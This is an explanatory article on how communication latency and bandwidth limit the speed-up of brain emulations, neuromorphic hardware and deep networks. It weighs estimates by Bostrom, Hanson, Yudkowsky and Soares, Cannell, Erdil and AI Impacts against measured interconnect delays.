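# Does a fast brain-like computer need low-latency interconnects? Communication delay and the speed limits of neural-style AI

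## What the question asks: signals, delays and speed-up

A brain-like computer is a machine that works as a brain does at some chosen level of detail. It has a very large number of simple units, each constantly exchanging signals with thousands of others. In a brain these units are neurons, which signal to one another with electrical pulses lasting one or two milliseconds (thousandths of a second). A transistor switches in well under a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), about a million times faster. Some writers on artificial intelligence infer that a machine with the brain's layout but electronic parts could think thousands or millions of times faster than a person.

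Critics of that inference point out that a network the size of a brain does not fit on one chip, so many signals have to cross a link to another chip, and faster transistors shorten that trip only a little. A computer's interconnect is the set of wires, links and switches that join its parts. How short its delays must be depends on how fast the machine is meant to run and how long the same signals take in a brain.

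### How a neuron signals

The textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, divides a typical neuron into three parts. Branching fibres called dendrites collect signals from other neurons. The cell body, or soma, adds them up, and a long fibre called the axon carries the output away. Each incoming signal shifts the voltage across the cell's membrane by about a thousandth of a volt, and the shift soon fades. The neuron produces an output only when the voltage climbs 20 to 30 thousandths of a volt above its resting value, which takes about 20 to 50 incoming signals within a short time. The output is a spike, a brief pulse of about a tenth of a volt. The spikes of one neuron all look alike and keep their shape along the axon, so only their number and timing carry information. Timing also matters to the receiving neuron, because a spike that arrives after the effects of earlier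 ones have faded may contribute nothing.

The axon branches, and each branch ends at a synapse, a junction where the spike releases a chemical that acts on the next neuron. Two delays separate a spike from its effect. The conduction delay is the time the spike takes to travel along the axon, and the synaptic delay is the time between its arrival at the synapse and the response in the receiving neuron. Simulations usually combine the two into one number for each connection.

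A neuron in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, often sends each spike to more than 10,000 targets, according to Gerstner and colleagues. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) gives 1,000 to 10,000 connections per neuron in the cortex and as many as 100,000 in the cerebellum. Many of an axon's branches end close to the cell, but an axon can also run several centimetres into another region of the brain, forming a long-range connection. Neurons fire rarely by electronic standards. In *Communication Architecture Enabling 100x Accelerated Simulation of Biological Neural Networks*, Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues (2020) assume an average of 10 spikes a second, a little above the 7 or so that the brain's energy supply permits. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, that comes to 100,000 synaptic events (deliveries of one spike across one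 synapse) per neuron per second.

### Latency and bandwidth, serial speed and throughput

The speed of a link can mean either its latency or its bandwidth. Latency is the time between sending a message and its arrival, however small the message. Bandwidth is the amount of data the link can carry per second. TidBITS's *Bandwidth and Latency*, an explainer from the days of telephone modems, illustrates the difference with airliners. A Boeing 747 and a Boeing 737 both cruise at around 500 miles per hour, but the 747 carries 500 passengers and the 737 only 150. The 747 can move a crowd in fewer trips, but it doesn't get a single traveller to London any sooner. Concorde was faster, cruising at 1,350 miles per hour, but had only 100 seats. An airline can add capacity by buying more 747s, but this doesn't shorten the flight. Similarly, engineers can run ten links side by side to get ten times the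 bandwidth, but the latency stays the same.

Latency accounts for nearly all of the time it takes to deliver a single spike. Kauth and colleagues allow 128 bits for a spike message, including the error check, and a fast modern link puts those bits on the wire in a few nanoseconds. The rest of the delivery time comes from the distance travelled and the electronics at either end.

"Thinking faster" can mean higher throughput or higher serial speed, which is the pace of a single train of thought. If a data centre runs a thousand copies of one mind, each at human pace, its throughput is a thousand times that of one copy, but its serial speed is the same. Some work divides easily among copies. For example, a neuroscientist who wants to try a model with a thousand different settings can run them all at once. Learning is harder to divide, because what a network learns in one hour depends on what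 it learned in the hour before. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for wanting faster simulations, since lasting changes in synapses take hours or days of biological time. The claim that an electronic brain could think a million times faster than a person is about serial speed.

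### Speed-up and real-time factor

A system's speed-up is how many times faster than biological time it runs. At 100×, the machine completes 100 seconds of brain activity in one second. At 1,000,000×, it completes about eleven and a half days of brain activity in one second.

Research papers more often quote the inverse, the real-time factor. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, define it as

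real-time factor = time on the clock ÷ biological time simulated

so that a factor of 1 means the simulation keeps pace with the brain, 10 means it runs ten times slower, and 0.05 means it runs twenty times faster. Senk and colleagues also warn of a confusion over words. Elsewhere in computing, "speedup" compares the time a job takes on one processor with the time it takes on many, and a program can do splendidly by that measure while running far slower than a brain. Schöfmann and colleagues use the word in the biological sense when they report a record of 22.7×, a real-time factor of 0.044, for a model of a small patch of cortex with about 77,000 neurons. At that rate a day of brain activity takes a little over an hour. At 100×, the goal that they attribute to the field, it would take under fifteen minutes.

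### The latency budget

Speeding up a brain means speeding up everything in it, including the time its signals spend in transit. Take a spike that needs 10 milliseconds (ms) to get from one region to another. In a machine that runs at 100×, everything that happens in those 10 ms has to fit into a hundredth of the time, so the message that stands for the spike has 0.1 ms to reach its target. This is the latency budget:

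latency budget = biological delay ÷ speed-up

The table gives the budget for delays of three sizes. A microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second, and a nanosecond (ns) is a thousandth of a microsecond.

| Biological delay | Budget at 1× | Budget at 100× | Budget at 1,000× | Budget at 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 0.1 ms | 1 µs | 100 ns | 0.1 ns |
| 1 ms | 1 ms | 10 µs | 1 µs | 1 ns |
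| 10 ms | 10 ms | 100 µs | 10 µs | 10 ns |

All three delays are realistic. Kauth and colleagues use a simulation time step of 0.1 ms because the shortest axon delays are about that long, and they take 1 ms as the minimum delay on the insulated fibres that join distant areas. A spike travelling at 10 metres per second, a speed well within the range of nerve fibres, takes 10 ms to cover 10 centimetres.

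The speed of light limits how far a signal can travel within the time budgets in the last column. Light in glass fibre travels about 200 million metres per second, according to a University of Delaware networking course. It covers about 2 metres in 10 ns, 20 centimetres in the 1 ns budget for a 1 ms delay, and 2 centimetres in the 0.1 ns budget for a 0.1 ms delay. Better equipment cannot lower this minimum delay. According to APNIC's *Is it bandwidth or latency?* (2024), a signal from Japan to Europe takes around 60 ms even with no routers or switches on the way.

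A real link has less time than the table allows, because the same time budget must also cover computing. At a 100× speed-up with 0.1 ms steps, the machine Kauth and colleagues envision must both update every neuron and deliver every spike within one microsecond.

Dividing a connection's biological delay by a link's latency gives the highest speed-up at which the link can still deliver spikes on time. BrainScaleS-2, a system from Heidelberg University whose chips imitate neurons with analogue circuits, runs at a speed-up of about 1,000×. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025) reports measured latencies of 0.9 to 1.3 µs for a spike travelling from one chip to another, which at that speed-up corresponds to roughly 1 ms in a brain. If a connection has a biological delay of 10 ms, the spike arrives early, and a system that can store spikes could hold it until it was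 due. With a delay of 0.1 ms, the spike would arrive too late unless both neurons were on the same chip.

When a message misses its delay budget, an ordinary computer that simulates neurons in software can wait for it, so the result stays correct but the speed-up falls. Analogue circuits like those of BrainScaleS-2 run continuously and cannot wait, so the spike arrives late and the network behaves differently from the one its designers specified. Ilmberger and Schemmel note that users can reduce the speed-up, within limits, if late spikes are a problem for a particular network.

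Software simulations also show which delays matter most. A large machine is made up of nodes, which are processors or tightly joined groups of processors, and each node simulates its own share of the neurons. Schöfmann and colleagues explain that a node can run on its own only until a spike from another node could reach its neurons. This interval is set by the minimum delay, the shortest delay of any connection between nodes, and at the end of it all the nodes must exchange spikes. A few short-delay connections between nodes can therefore slow the whole machine, even if most connections have longer delays. With a minimum delay of 0.1 ms and a speed-up of 100×, the nodes must exchange spikes a million times a second. If every connection with a delay under 1 ms stayed inside a node, 100,000 exchanges a second would be enough.

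Bandwidth also matters. Moradi and Manohar (2018), in *The Impact of On-chip Communication on Memory Technologies for Neuromorphic Systems*, describe a "double penalty" for running faster than biology, because more spikes cross the network each second and each has less time to arrive. Spikes that share a link also queue, which blurs their timing. Moradi and Manohar consider a million neurons that fire 10 times a second, split evenly between two halves of a machine. The traffic alone requires capacity for 5 million spikes a second between the halves, but keeping the timing accurate to 0.1 ms raises this to about 50 billion. This is a worst case, in which a whole second's worth of spikes crosses at once and neurons are no more likely to connect to nearby neurons than to distant ones. Accepting an error of 1 ms cuts the required capacity by a factor of ten. Even so, the example shows why a link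 may need far more bandwidth than its average traffic, since spare capacity keeps queues short and latency low.

### Emulations, spiking hardware and deep networks

"Brain-like" covers machines that differ in how much of the brain's timing they have to keep.

An emulation reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave like it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, require that it produce the brain's outputs through the same internal causes. They contrast it with a language model trained on someone's diary, which may catch the writer's style but will probably invent an answer when asked about a childhood memory the diary omits. The biological delays are part of the brain being emulated, so an engineer who lengthens them has changed that brain. Nobody knows how much change it would tolerate, since Zanichelli and colleagues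 stress that the field has yet to establish which biological details a faithful emulation needs. They ask for a time resolution of microseconds or finer for processes inside a cell. One chip can hold a whole cell, so this requirement adds more to the computing than to the traffic between chips.

Spiking hardware, usually called neuromorphic, borrows the brain's way of signalling without copying any particular brain. The arrival times of spikes carry information, and Moradi and Manohar conclude that the communication network must deliver them with a predictable latency. But designers choose the delays, and can put neurons that need quick exchange on the same chip or pick a neural network that suits the links. Ilmberger and Schemmel suggest that neural networks may avoid the latency between chips entirely if signals flow only forwards and each layer sits on a single chip.

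The deep networks behind today's language models have no biological delays to preserve. Moradi and Manohar leave them out of their analysis because engineers designed their communication for function, not to mimic biology, and the scale that Zanichelli and colleagues use to rate brain models lists ordinary artificial networks under "no concept of time". Without a biological delay to divide, the formula for the latency budget doesn't apply, and even "speed-up" becomes a loose comparison between the pace of the network's output and that of a person. Latency still slows these networks, because a language model must finish one token (a word or part of one) before it can write the next. If the model is spread over many chips, the delays of the links add to every step. A late message postpones the answer without altering it, so the question for a deep network is how much waiting each step involves.

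There are three competing views of these limits. The most optimistic is that the speed of electronics carries over to the whole machine, so a brain-like computer could run thousands or millions of times faster than a brain. Kauth and colleagues instead call communication latency the critical limitation on high speed-ups, and others who share their view expect the links to limit a brain-like machine's speed long before its transistors do. The third view is that the brain's own long-range connections are slow enough that a brain-like machine can tolerate slow links. *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks* (2026) lends support to this view with a simulation that gains speed by exchanging spikes often within a brain area and less often between areas.

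## The view that electronic speed carries over to brain-like machines

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes one of the fullest cases for the optimistic view in *Superintelligence* (2014). A brain emulation running 10,000 times faster than a biological brain, he writes, could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times faster, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom argues in an endnote that physics permits a speed-up of at least a million times, because light is more than a million times faster than a nerve signal and transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. He also notes that a spike at a synapse gives off more than a million times the minimum heat that thermodynamics requires.

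Other writers start from similar ratios and estimate speed-ups between 10,000 and a few million. Their estimates differ mainly because they assume different numbers of electronic steps for each step in a brain. They also assume different travel times for signals between parts of the machine, and some leave that time out.

### Signal speed and the size of the machine

Bostrom puts the peak firing rate of neurons at about 200 times a second, against 2 billion cycles a second for a microprocessor, which is ten million times faster. Because neurons are so slow, the brain cannot fit much more than a hundred consecutive steps into a second, and it compensates by doing a great deal in parallel at each step. This supports the optimists, since a machine that copied the brain's method would need only about a hundred rounds of signalling for each second of thought. At a speedup of 1,000,000×, however,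 all hundred rounds would have to fit into a microsecond, leaving 10 ns per round for both computing and signal travel.

Bostrom deals with signal travel time in a separate argument about size. If any two parts of a system must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 ms, each one-way trip can take up to 5 ms. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres per second and cover 0.6 metres in that time, so the largest brain that meets the condition is a sphere 0.6 metres across, with a volume of 0.11 cubic metres. For the electronic system, Bostrom assumes signals at 70% of the speed of light, which is typical of cables and optical fibre. These cover 1,050 kilometres in 5 ms, and a sphere of that diameter has a volume of 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet. Both of Bostrom's figures are correct. The electronic system has about 5 × 10¹⁸ times the volume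 of the biological one.

One thought experiment, from an online debate about brain-like hardware, involves an artificial brain the size of the moon. A signal takes about 5 ms to pass from one biological neuron to the next, and in that time light travels about 1,500 kilometres, nearly the moon's radius. Signals in the artificial brain could therefore keep pace with those in a biological one as long as no connection ran more than about halfway through the moon. On this view, the speed of light will never be a problem for such computers, except where engineers use it inefficiently.

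Both of these giant machines run at human speed, so their speed-up is 1. At 1,000×, the 5 ms trip must take 5 µs, so the machine can be only a thousandth as wide. The table extends the two calculations to higher speeds.

| Speed-up | Time for a 5 ms trip | Distance light travels in a vacuum | Widest machine at 70% of light speed | Volume of that machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 5 ms | 1,500 km | 1,050 km | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ m³ |
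| 1,000× | 5 µs | 1.5 km | 1.05 km | 6.1 × 10⁸ m³ |
| 10,000× | 0.5 µs | 150 m | 105 m | 610,000 m³ |
| 1,000,000× | 5 ns | 1.5 m | 1.05 m | 0.61 m³ |

Faster signals allow a larger machine or a faster one, but not the full gain in both. At a speed-up of about 1.75 million, Bostrom's dwarf-planet-sized machine shrinks to a sphere 0.6 metres across, the same size as the largest brain that nerve signals allow. Even these sizes are overestimates, because they allot the whole 5 ms to signal travel and leave no time for computing or for the electronics at either end of a link. Communication speed is also harder to increase than processor speed. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, finds that computation is far from its physical speed limits but communication has already reached them.

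Bostrom notes that the speed of light matters more as minds get faster, but he applies this mainly to communication between minds. To a mind running at a million times human speed, sending a message around the globe would feel as slow as a jet flight does to a person, so fast minds working as a team might have to run on computers in the same building. He addresses delays inside a single mind only in the endnote, which lists light-speed communication and the volume needed to hold the mind among the ultimate limits on speed.

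### Counting electronic steps per spike

In *The Age of Em*, which describes a future society of brain emulations, or "ems", the economist Robin Hanson (2016) estimates computing time and signalling time separately. A real neuron takes at least 20 ms to react, while the fastest electronic circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program could work out one neuron's firing in 10,000 of those cycles, it would take 15 ns, making it a little over a million times faster than the neuron. Since quite complex parallel programs can run in 10,000 cycles, Hanson judges a speed-up of at least a million feasible, provided that energy and cooling are cheap enough to make such fast circuits worth using. With slower circuits, such as Bostrom's 2 GHz microprocessor, 10,000 cycles take 5 µs, and the speed-up drops to 4,000×.

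Hanson compares signal speeds in nerve fibres, which range from 0.5 to 120 metres per second, with those on circuit boards, which are about half the speed of light. Signals on circuit boards are therefore between one million and 300 million times faster. Hanson treats this ratio as the maximum speed-up for an emulation the size of a human brain if signal delays are the limiting factor. The lower end of the range is the safer guide, because spikes that travel along the brain's fastest fibres must also arrive on time in a faithful emulation.

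The assumption about size is just as important. A human brain is about 15 centimetres long. If the emulation's hardware were 15 metres across, every connection would be about a hundred times longer, and the lower figure would fall from about a million to about 10,000. Conversely, Hanson notes that smaller em brains could run proportionally faster.

According to *The Age of Em*, the cost of running an em probably rises in proportion to its speed, up to at least a million times human pace. Because the brain does so much in parallel, an owner who wanted a faster em could divide the work among more processors. But extra processors take up space, which lengthens some of the connections, and at some point the time saved on computing is lost waiting for signals. Cost therefore stays proportional to speed only if the links are fast enough to keep all the processors busy.

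Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a lower estimate in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire at most a hundred times a second. They argue that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person even if it needed 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike. At a billion operations a second, the machine would do the work of a million spikes in the time a neuron takes to fire a hundred times.

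Their online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, explains what the 1,000 operations stand for. Yudkowsky and Soares start with a crude model in which each neuron is either firing or silent, and fixed circuits compute which neurons will fire next. Such a device would run at transistor speed, but they accept that it would probably be too simple to do a brain's work, and it could not learn. So they suppose instead that hundreds of transistors represent each neuron's state and must change 1,000 times in sequence for every spike. The length of this sequence determines the speed, because transistors working in parallel add no time. They leave out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, though they would be surprised if it needed much more than 1,000 sequential steps.

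Yudkowsky and Soares's example allows 1 µs per spike, all of it for computing and none for travel. Ilmberger and Schemmel measured a delay of about 1 µs when sending a spike between chips on BrainScaleS-2. Adding this delay would make the speed-up about 5,000×, which is still in the same range. A link that took 10 µs instead would cut it to about 900×.

Those figures are based on the assumption that a spike has 10 ms of biological time to arrive, which is the interval between a fast neuron's spikes. Many connections in a brain have shorter delays. At 10,000×, a connection with a 1 ms delay would have to deliver its spike within 0.1 µs, so the two neurons would need to be on the same chip or joined by a much faster link.

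### An artificial cortex with memory at every connection

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *True Sources of Disagreement* objected to comparisons of clock speeds because neurons store their memory locally, whereas a processor may have to wait for data to make the round trip from another chip. Jacob Cannell's essay *Fast Minds and Slow Computers* (2011) describes a hypothetical artificial cortex that would avoid most of these trips. It would be made of memristors, components whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them. Each memristor would both store the strength of one connection and do that connection's arithmetic.

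The design needs about 10¹⁴ memristors, roughly one per synapse. Cannell put their cost at around $200,000, assuming memory prices would halve within a few years. If the circuits switched billions of times a second, the artificial cortex could run millions of times faster than a biological one. At a million times biological speed, it would experience a year every 30 seconds.

Cannell treats communication as a question of bandwidth, and estimates that spikes between brain regions carry about 100 gigabits a second. At a million times the speed, that becomes 100 petabits (10¹⁷ bits) a second. Cannell calls this requirement "staggering" but expects optical links built into chips to meet it eventually, in a machine that might use a megawatt of power.

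The design also needs short distances, because more bandwidth would not make each spike arrive sooner. Cannell observes that the chips of 2010 were already about as densely packed as the brain's circuits, which suggests such distances are possible. If the machine's whole cortex fitted into the volume of a brain, a signal in glass fibre could cross it in under 1 ns. That is the time allowed for a connection that takes 1 ms in the brain if the machine runs 1,000,000 times faster. The machine would then have to shed a megawatt of heat from little more than a litre. Spreading the parts out would make cooling easier but increase the signal delay.

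### A machine with one multiplier per connection

An engineer who works on chips for running trained AI models gives a more detailed estimate in a comment on Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay that calls clock speed a misleading guide to the speed of thought. A brain has separate hardware for every connection, and the engineer puts its working rate at 1,000 to 2,000 steps a second. An artificial network could also have a small circuit for each connection, which would multiply the incoming signal by the connection's strength and add the result to a running total.

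A network with 175 billion connections, the size the engineer assumes for the language model GPT-3.5, would need 175 billion of these multipliers. The engineer calculates that an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, has about 564,000, so the machine would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. The engineer cites a rumour that each running copy of GPT-4 used 128 H100s, about 1/2,400 of that amount. Running one step per clock cycle at the H100's clock rate of 1.755 GHz, the machine would be one to two million times faster than a brain.

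Erdil replied that so much silicon would be too large to run at that rate. A single chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about 2 square kilometres, and light needs about 3 µs to travel one kilometre. A clock shared by the whole chip could tick only about 300,000 times a second, or 300 times the brain's rate. The engineer answered that the machine would consist of something like 10,000 chips, not one chip with one clock. Optical links would join the chips, and each layer of the network would have its own cluster of them.

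The engineer then uses human reaction time to work out how fast the chips must run. A person takes about 300 ms to react to an event. The signal spends about 3.5 ms of that in the optic nerve and another 100 ms traveling to a limb. The engineer gives the remainder as 187 ms, although the correct figure is about 197 ms. At 1,000 steps a second, 187 ms allows 187 layers of neurons to act one after another.

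To run a million times faster, the machine must get through those 187 layers in 187 ns, or 1 ns per layer. The engineer allows ten clock cycles for each layer: one for the multiplication and nine for everything else, including synchronising the chips. Ten cycles in 1 ns require a clock rate of 10 GHz. But the machine also saves the time that nerve signals take in the body. The engineer assumes one metre of hollow-core optical fibre in total, which light crosses in 3.35 ns. That leaves nearly all of the 300 ns for computing, so a clock rate of 6.25 GHz would be enough, or about 6.6 GHz with 197 layers. At the H100's own clock rate, the 187 layers would take just over 1 µs, for a speed-up of about 280,000×.

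Another participant in the discussion argues that electronics have plenty of power available to run fast. A high-end processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre if it is a millimetre thick, compared with about 0.01 for a brain. This comparison supports a faster clock within a chip, but more power does not reduce the time a signal takes to travel between chips.

The weakest part of the engineer's estimate is the metre of fibre, which allows about 5 millimetres for each of the 187 layers. If each H100 has about 1,000 square millimetres of silicon, as Erdil assumes, the whole machine has about 310 square metres, or about 1.7 square metres per layer. Signals would often have to travel something like a metre to reach the next layer. At a metre per layer, they would spend over 600 ns in transit, which, added to the 300 ns of computing, would reduce the speed-up from a million times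 to about 325,000 times. Stacking the chips would shorten the distances, if engineers could cool the stack.

The electronics at the ends of each link could add far more delay than the distance does. If a signal took 1 µs to pass from one layer to the next, about as long as it takes between chips on BrainScaleS-2, the 187 layers would need 187 µs for communication alone, and the machine would run at about 1,600×. To reach 1,000,000×, the engineer's design needs links that add almost nothing to the travel time of light. The engineer doubts that anyone will build it anyway, because slower systems that share their hardware among many tasks get more economic value from the same silicon and power.

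## The view that communication holds the speed-up down

Writers who doubt the large speed-ups start with the time needed to deliver signals, whereas most of the optimists start with the time electronics need to do one neuron's work and then add a little for delivery. Each neuron exchanges signals with thousands of others, the doubters argue, so any two neurons are only a few connections apart, and every part of the brain soon needs signals from every other part. Each added processor increases computing power, but it also increases the distance signals must travel and the amount of traffic, because more of the brain's connections then run between processors.

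Simple arithmetic supports the claim about short paths. A neuron with 10,000 targets could reach 100 million neurons in two steps and a trillion in three, about ten times the number in a human brain. Real neurons reach fewer because neighbours share many of their targets, but a few steps probably link most pairs.

The inference from short paths to heavy traffic is weaker. A signal reaches a neuron three steps away through the spikes of the neurons in between, so the machine doesn't have to send that neuron a separate message. Traffic between processors depends on how many connections cross between them, and engineers can reduce that number by placing closely connected neurons on the same processor.

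### Why extra processors stop helping

Holden Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* (2021), an essay about a world in which people could instantly copy themselves, led readers to debate whether a data centre should run many emulated minds or a few fast ones. One reader favoured the fast ones, arguing that adding processors should raise a mind's speed almost in proportion. A large data centre had about 100,000 processors and a brain has about 100 billion neurons, so each processor would still have a million neurons to simulate. The reader guessed that a million machines might run one mind 500,000 times faster than a single machine could.

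Another reader answered that the processors would have to wait for one another. Giving each of a language model's 173 billion connections its own processor would not make the model run 173 billion times faster, because each processor needs results from others before it can start. The general rule, known as Amdahl's law, is that the part of a job that cannot be divided limits the gain from dividing the rest.

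Latency limits the speed-up because it doesn't shrink as nodes are added. Suppose one node needs 1 ms to compute 1 ms of brain activity, and that all nodes must then exchange spikes, which takes 10 µs however many nodes there are. With 100 nodes, computing takes 10 µs, so the total is 20 µs and the speed-up is 50×. With 1,000 nodes, computing takes only 1 µs, but the total is still 11 µs, for a speed-up of 91×. Adding more nodes can never bring the speed-up above 100×. If the exchange took 1 µs, the limit would be 1,000×.

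Bandwidth can also limit the speed-up. A commenter in the same debate suspected that emulating a brain takes a great deal of communication and comparatively little computing, and illustrated the problem with made-up numbers. Running the emulation at human speed takes 10 units of computing and 1 unit of data transfer per second. Each node can supply 10 units of each, so one node is just enough. Doubling the speed requires a second node. Both nodes need all the data in half the time, so total traffic rises from 1 unit to 4. At triple speed it reaches 9, almost the 10 units that a node can carry, and the commenter concluded that adding more nodes would not help.

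The conclusion doesn't follow from those numbers. The commenter compares the whole machine's traffic with the capacity of one node, but each added node brings another 10 units of capacity.

| Speed-up | Nodes | Total traffic | Traffic into each node | Capacity of each node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2× | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 3× | 3 | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| 10× | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

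A threefold ceiling would be right if all the data had to pass through a single shared channel with the capacity of one node. If each node carries only its own traffic, the ceiling is about tenfold. It falls to about sixfold if each node must send a separate copy of its data to every other node, and sending and receiving draw on the same 10 units of capacity.

Every version still has a ceiling on the speed-up, because each node has to take in the whole brain's data however many nodes share the computing. The ceiling depends on how much data the emulation produces and how much of it each node needs, and the commenter had to guess both. If a node needed only a tenth of the data, the ceiling would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. The commenter accepted a reply along these lines, that signals in the brain travel slowly and mostly to nearby tissue, but still expected bandwidth to become the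 limit as speeds rose.

### How much traffic a brain carries

*Brain performance in TEPS*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, replaces the guesses with an estimate. TEPS, or "traversed edges per second", is the unit of a supercomputer benchmark. The benchmark builds a huge random network of points joined by lines, called edges. It starts at one point, visits every point joined to that one, then every point joined to those, and so on until it has covered the network. It does this from 64 random starting points, and the score is the number of edges the machine follows per second. Neighbouring points are often stored in the memories of different processors, so most of the work is moving data and very little is arithmetic.

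A brain can't run the program, but its synapses resemble edges, and a spike crossing a synapse resembles a step along one. AI Impacts therefore multiplies the number of synapses by the average firing rate:

brain's TEPS = (1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴

AI Impacts estimates that the brain produces 18 to 640 trillion synaptic events a second. The range is wide mostly because it is uncertain how often the average neuron fires. Kauth and colleagues assume much more active neurons. A hundred billion of those would produce 10¹⁶ events a second, about 16 times AI Impacts' upper figure, though neurons in the cortex are not typical of the whole brain.

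The estimate covers only signals between neurons, so a machine that also had to simulate the inside of each cell might have to move more data. It assumes that neurons that fire often have no more synapses than the rest. It also counts one step along an edge as equivalent to one spike at a synapse, although the timing of a spike carries information that an edge lacks. AI Impacts expects this to matter little, since doubling the number of possible arrival times adds only one bit to the message.

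The benchmark's networks also differ in shape from the brain. Their points have 32 edges on average, while a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400 connections, counting both incoming and outgoing ones. The largest benchmark networks, however, had about 2.2 trillion points, over twenty times the number of neurons in a brain. AI Impacts thinks the total number of edges matters more than how they are distributed. It also expects random networks to be especially hard for a computer to handle, so a brain with many local connections may be easier.

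AI Impacts argues that this traffic is likely to be the bottleneck because supercomputer engineers find that the connections a machine needs grow faster than its number of processors. It also points out that people usually ran artificial neural networks on single machines at the time, because communication between processors took so many resources. Finally, it notes that the brain uses at least a tenth of its energy on communication, and that axons and other wiring make up much of its mass. The brain probably would not have evolved to devote so much to communication if it were not valuable.

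The biological evidence is the hardest to apply to electronics. Brains devote a lot of resources to axons, which shows that communication is useful to them and resource-intensive in living tissue, but a machine made of other materials has different resource needs. AI Impacts accepts that a different architecture might have a different bottleneck.

AI Impacts' prices are now out of date. In November 2014, the fastest machine on the benchmark, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached about 24 trillion TEPS, near the bottom of the brain's range. At 2014 prices, matching a brain would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour, and AI Impacts expected the cost to fall below $100 an hour within seven to fourteen years.

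Hardware has since moved well into the range. RIKEN (2025), a Japanese research institute, reported about 204 trillion TEPS for its Fugaku supercomputer in June 2025. Later that year, NVIDIA reached 410 trillion with 8,192 of its H100 chips. Taken at face value, the newer record is enough traffic to run a brain at between 0.6 and 23 times human speed. A speed-up of 1,000× would require between 44 and about 1,560 times as much traffic.

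The results also show that a machine's processor count is a poor guide to how well it communicates. On Graph500's June 2025 benchmark list, a cluster of 512 nodes with H100 chips scored about 127 trillion. The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 9,248 nodes, scored about 30 trillion on a graph of the same size. The two machines also ran different programs, so better software may account for part of the gap.

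TEPS measures traffic volume, but a brain-like machine also has to deliver each spike on time. NVIDIA's record run covered a network of 35 trillion edges, so one complete search took about 85 ms. If the search needed ten rounds, each lasted more than 8 ms on average. The benchmark counts only the total time, but a brain simulation with a minimum delay of 0.1 ms has to finish a round of messages every 0.1 ms just to match biological speed.

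Raising a network's throughput can also increase its latency. NVIDIA's engineers grouped small messages to use the network efficiently, a common technique that raises the number of edges per second. A message held until its group is full arrives later than it would alone. AI Impacts' estimate therefore gives a minimum bandwidth for a brain-like machine, but no figure for its latency.

### Clock speed and the time to produce a token

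Ege Erdil's 2024 essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives delay figures for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run language models. A GPU does very many multiplications at once. Its clock ticks about once a nanosecond, but Erdil argues that nothing useful gets done in one tick.

On Nvidia's A100, a GPU with a clock rate of 1.41 GHz, fetching data from the nearest shared memory on the chip takes about 30 clock cycles, or 21 ns. Fetching it from the next level of memory takes 200 to 350 cycles, or up to a quarter of a microsecond. A layer of an artificial neural network uses matrix multiplication to combine its incoming signals with the strengths of its connections. Because of the memory delays and the time needed to set up each operation, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 µs, or over 6,000 cycles. One large enough to keep the chip's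 arithmetic units busy takes at least 100 µs.

A language model has to do many of these steps in order. Erdil assumes about 100 layers with two multiplications each, none of which can start before the last has finished:

200 multiplications × 100 µs = 20 ms per token

At 20 ms per token, the model produces 50 tokens a second in any one text. The chip can work on many texts at once, but this raises only its total throughput.

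All of these delays arise inside a single chip, so Erdil's calculation doesn't cover the links between chips, which would add to the total. It does refute the simplest version of the optimistic argument, that a chip ticking a billion times a second is ten million times faster than a brain whose neurons fire a hundred times a second. Bostrom's figure for the brain is about a hundred consecutive steps a second, or one every 10 ms. The GPU in Erdil's calculation takes 100 µs per step, so it is only 100 times faster.

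But each multiplication takes 100 µs only if the chip is used efficiently, and an owner who cared only about speed could let arithmetic units sit idle. At 4.5 µs each, 200 multiplications would take 0.9 ms, and the model could produce about 1,100 tokens a second. Each step would then be over 2,000 times faster than the brain's. Real models could not run that fast on one A100, because their multiplications are far larger than the smallest possible one. Spreading each multiplication over many chips would reduce the work per chip, but the speed of the links between chips would then matter. Language models have become much faster since 2024, so 20 ms was typical rather than a lower limit.

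One reader objected that Erdil's point applies to brains too, since the interval between a neuron's spikes isn't the time a useful thought takes either. That is a fair objection to comparing a tick with a spike, but it doesn't justify the ten-million-fold ratio. A sensible comparison has to include how many steps each system takes to finish the same task and how long each step lasts.

In the discussion below the essay, Erdil roughly compares a model's writing speed with a person's. Fifty tokens a second is about 20 words, while a fast typist writes perhaps one word a second, so the model is about 20 times faster. Computers multiply long numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do. Erdil attributes the difference to the difficulty of the work, because a better model generally has more layers, which make each token take longer. GPT-4 was slower than the weaker GPT-3.5 for this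 reason.

Erdil prefers to compare total arithmetic rather than delay per token. A common estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough for the language models of 2024 to generate between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil therefore denies that those models think faster than people in any meaningful sense. However, total arithmetic measures throughput rather than serial speed.

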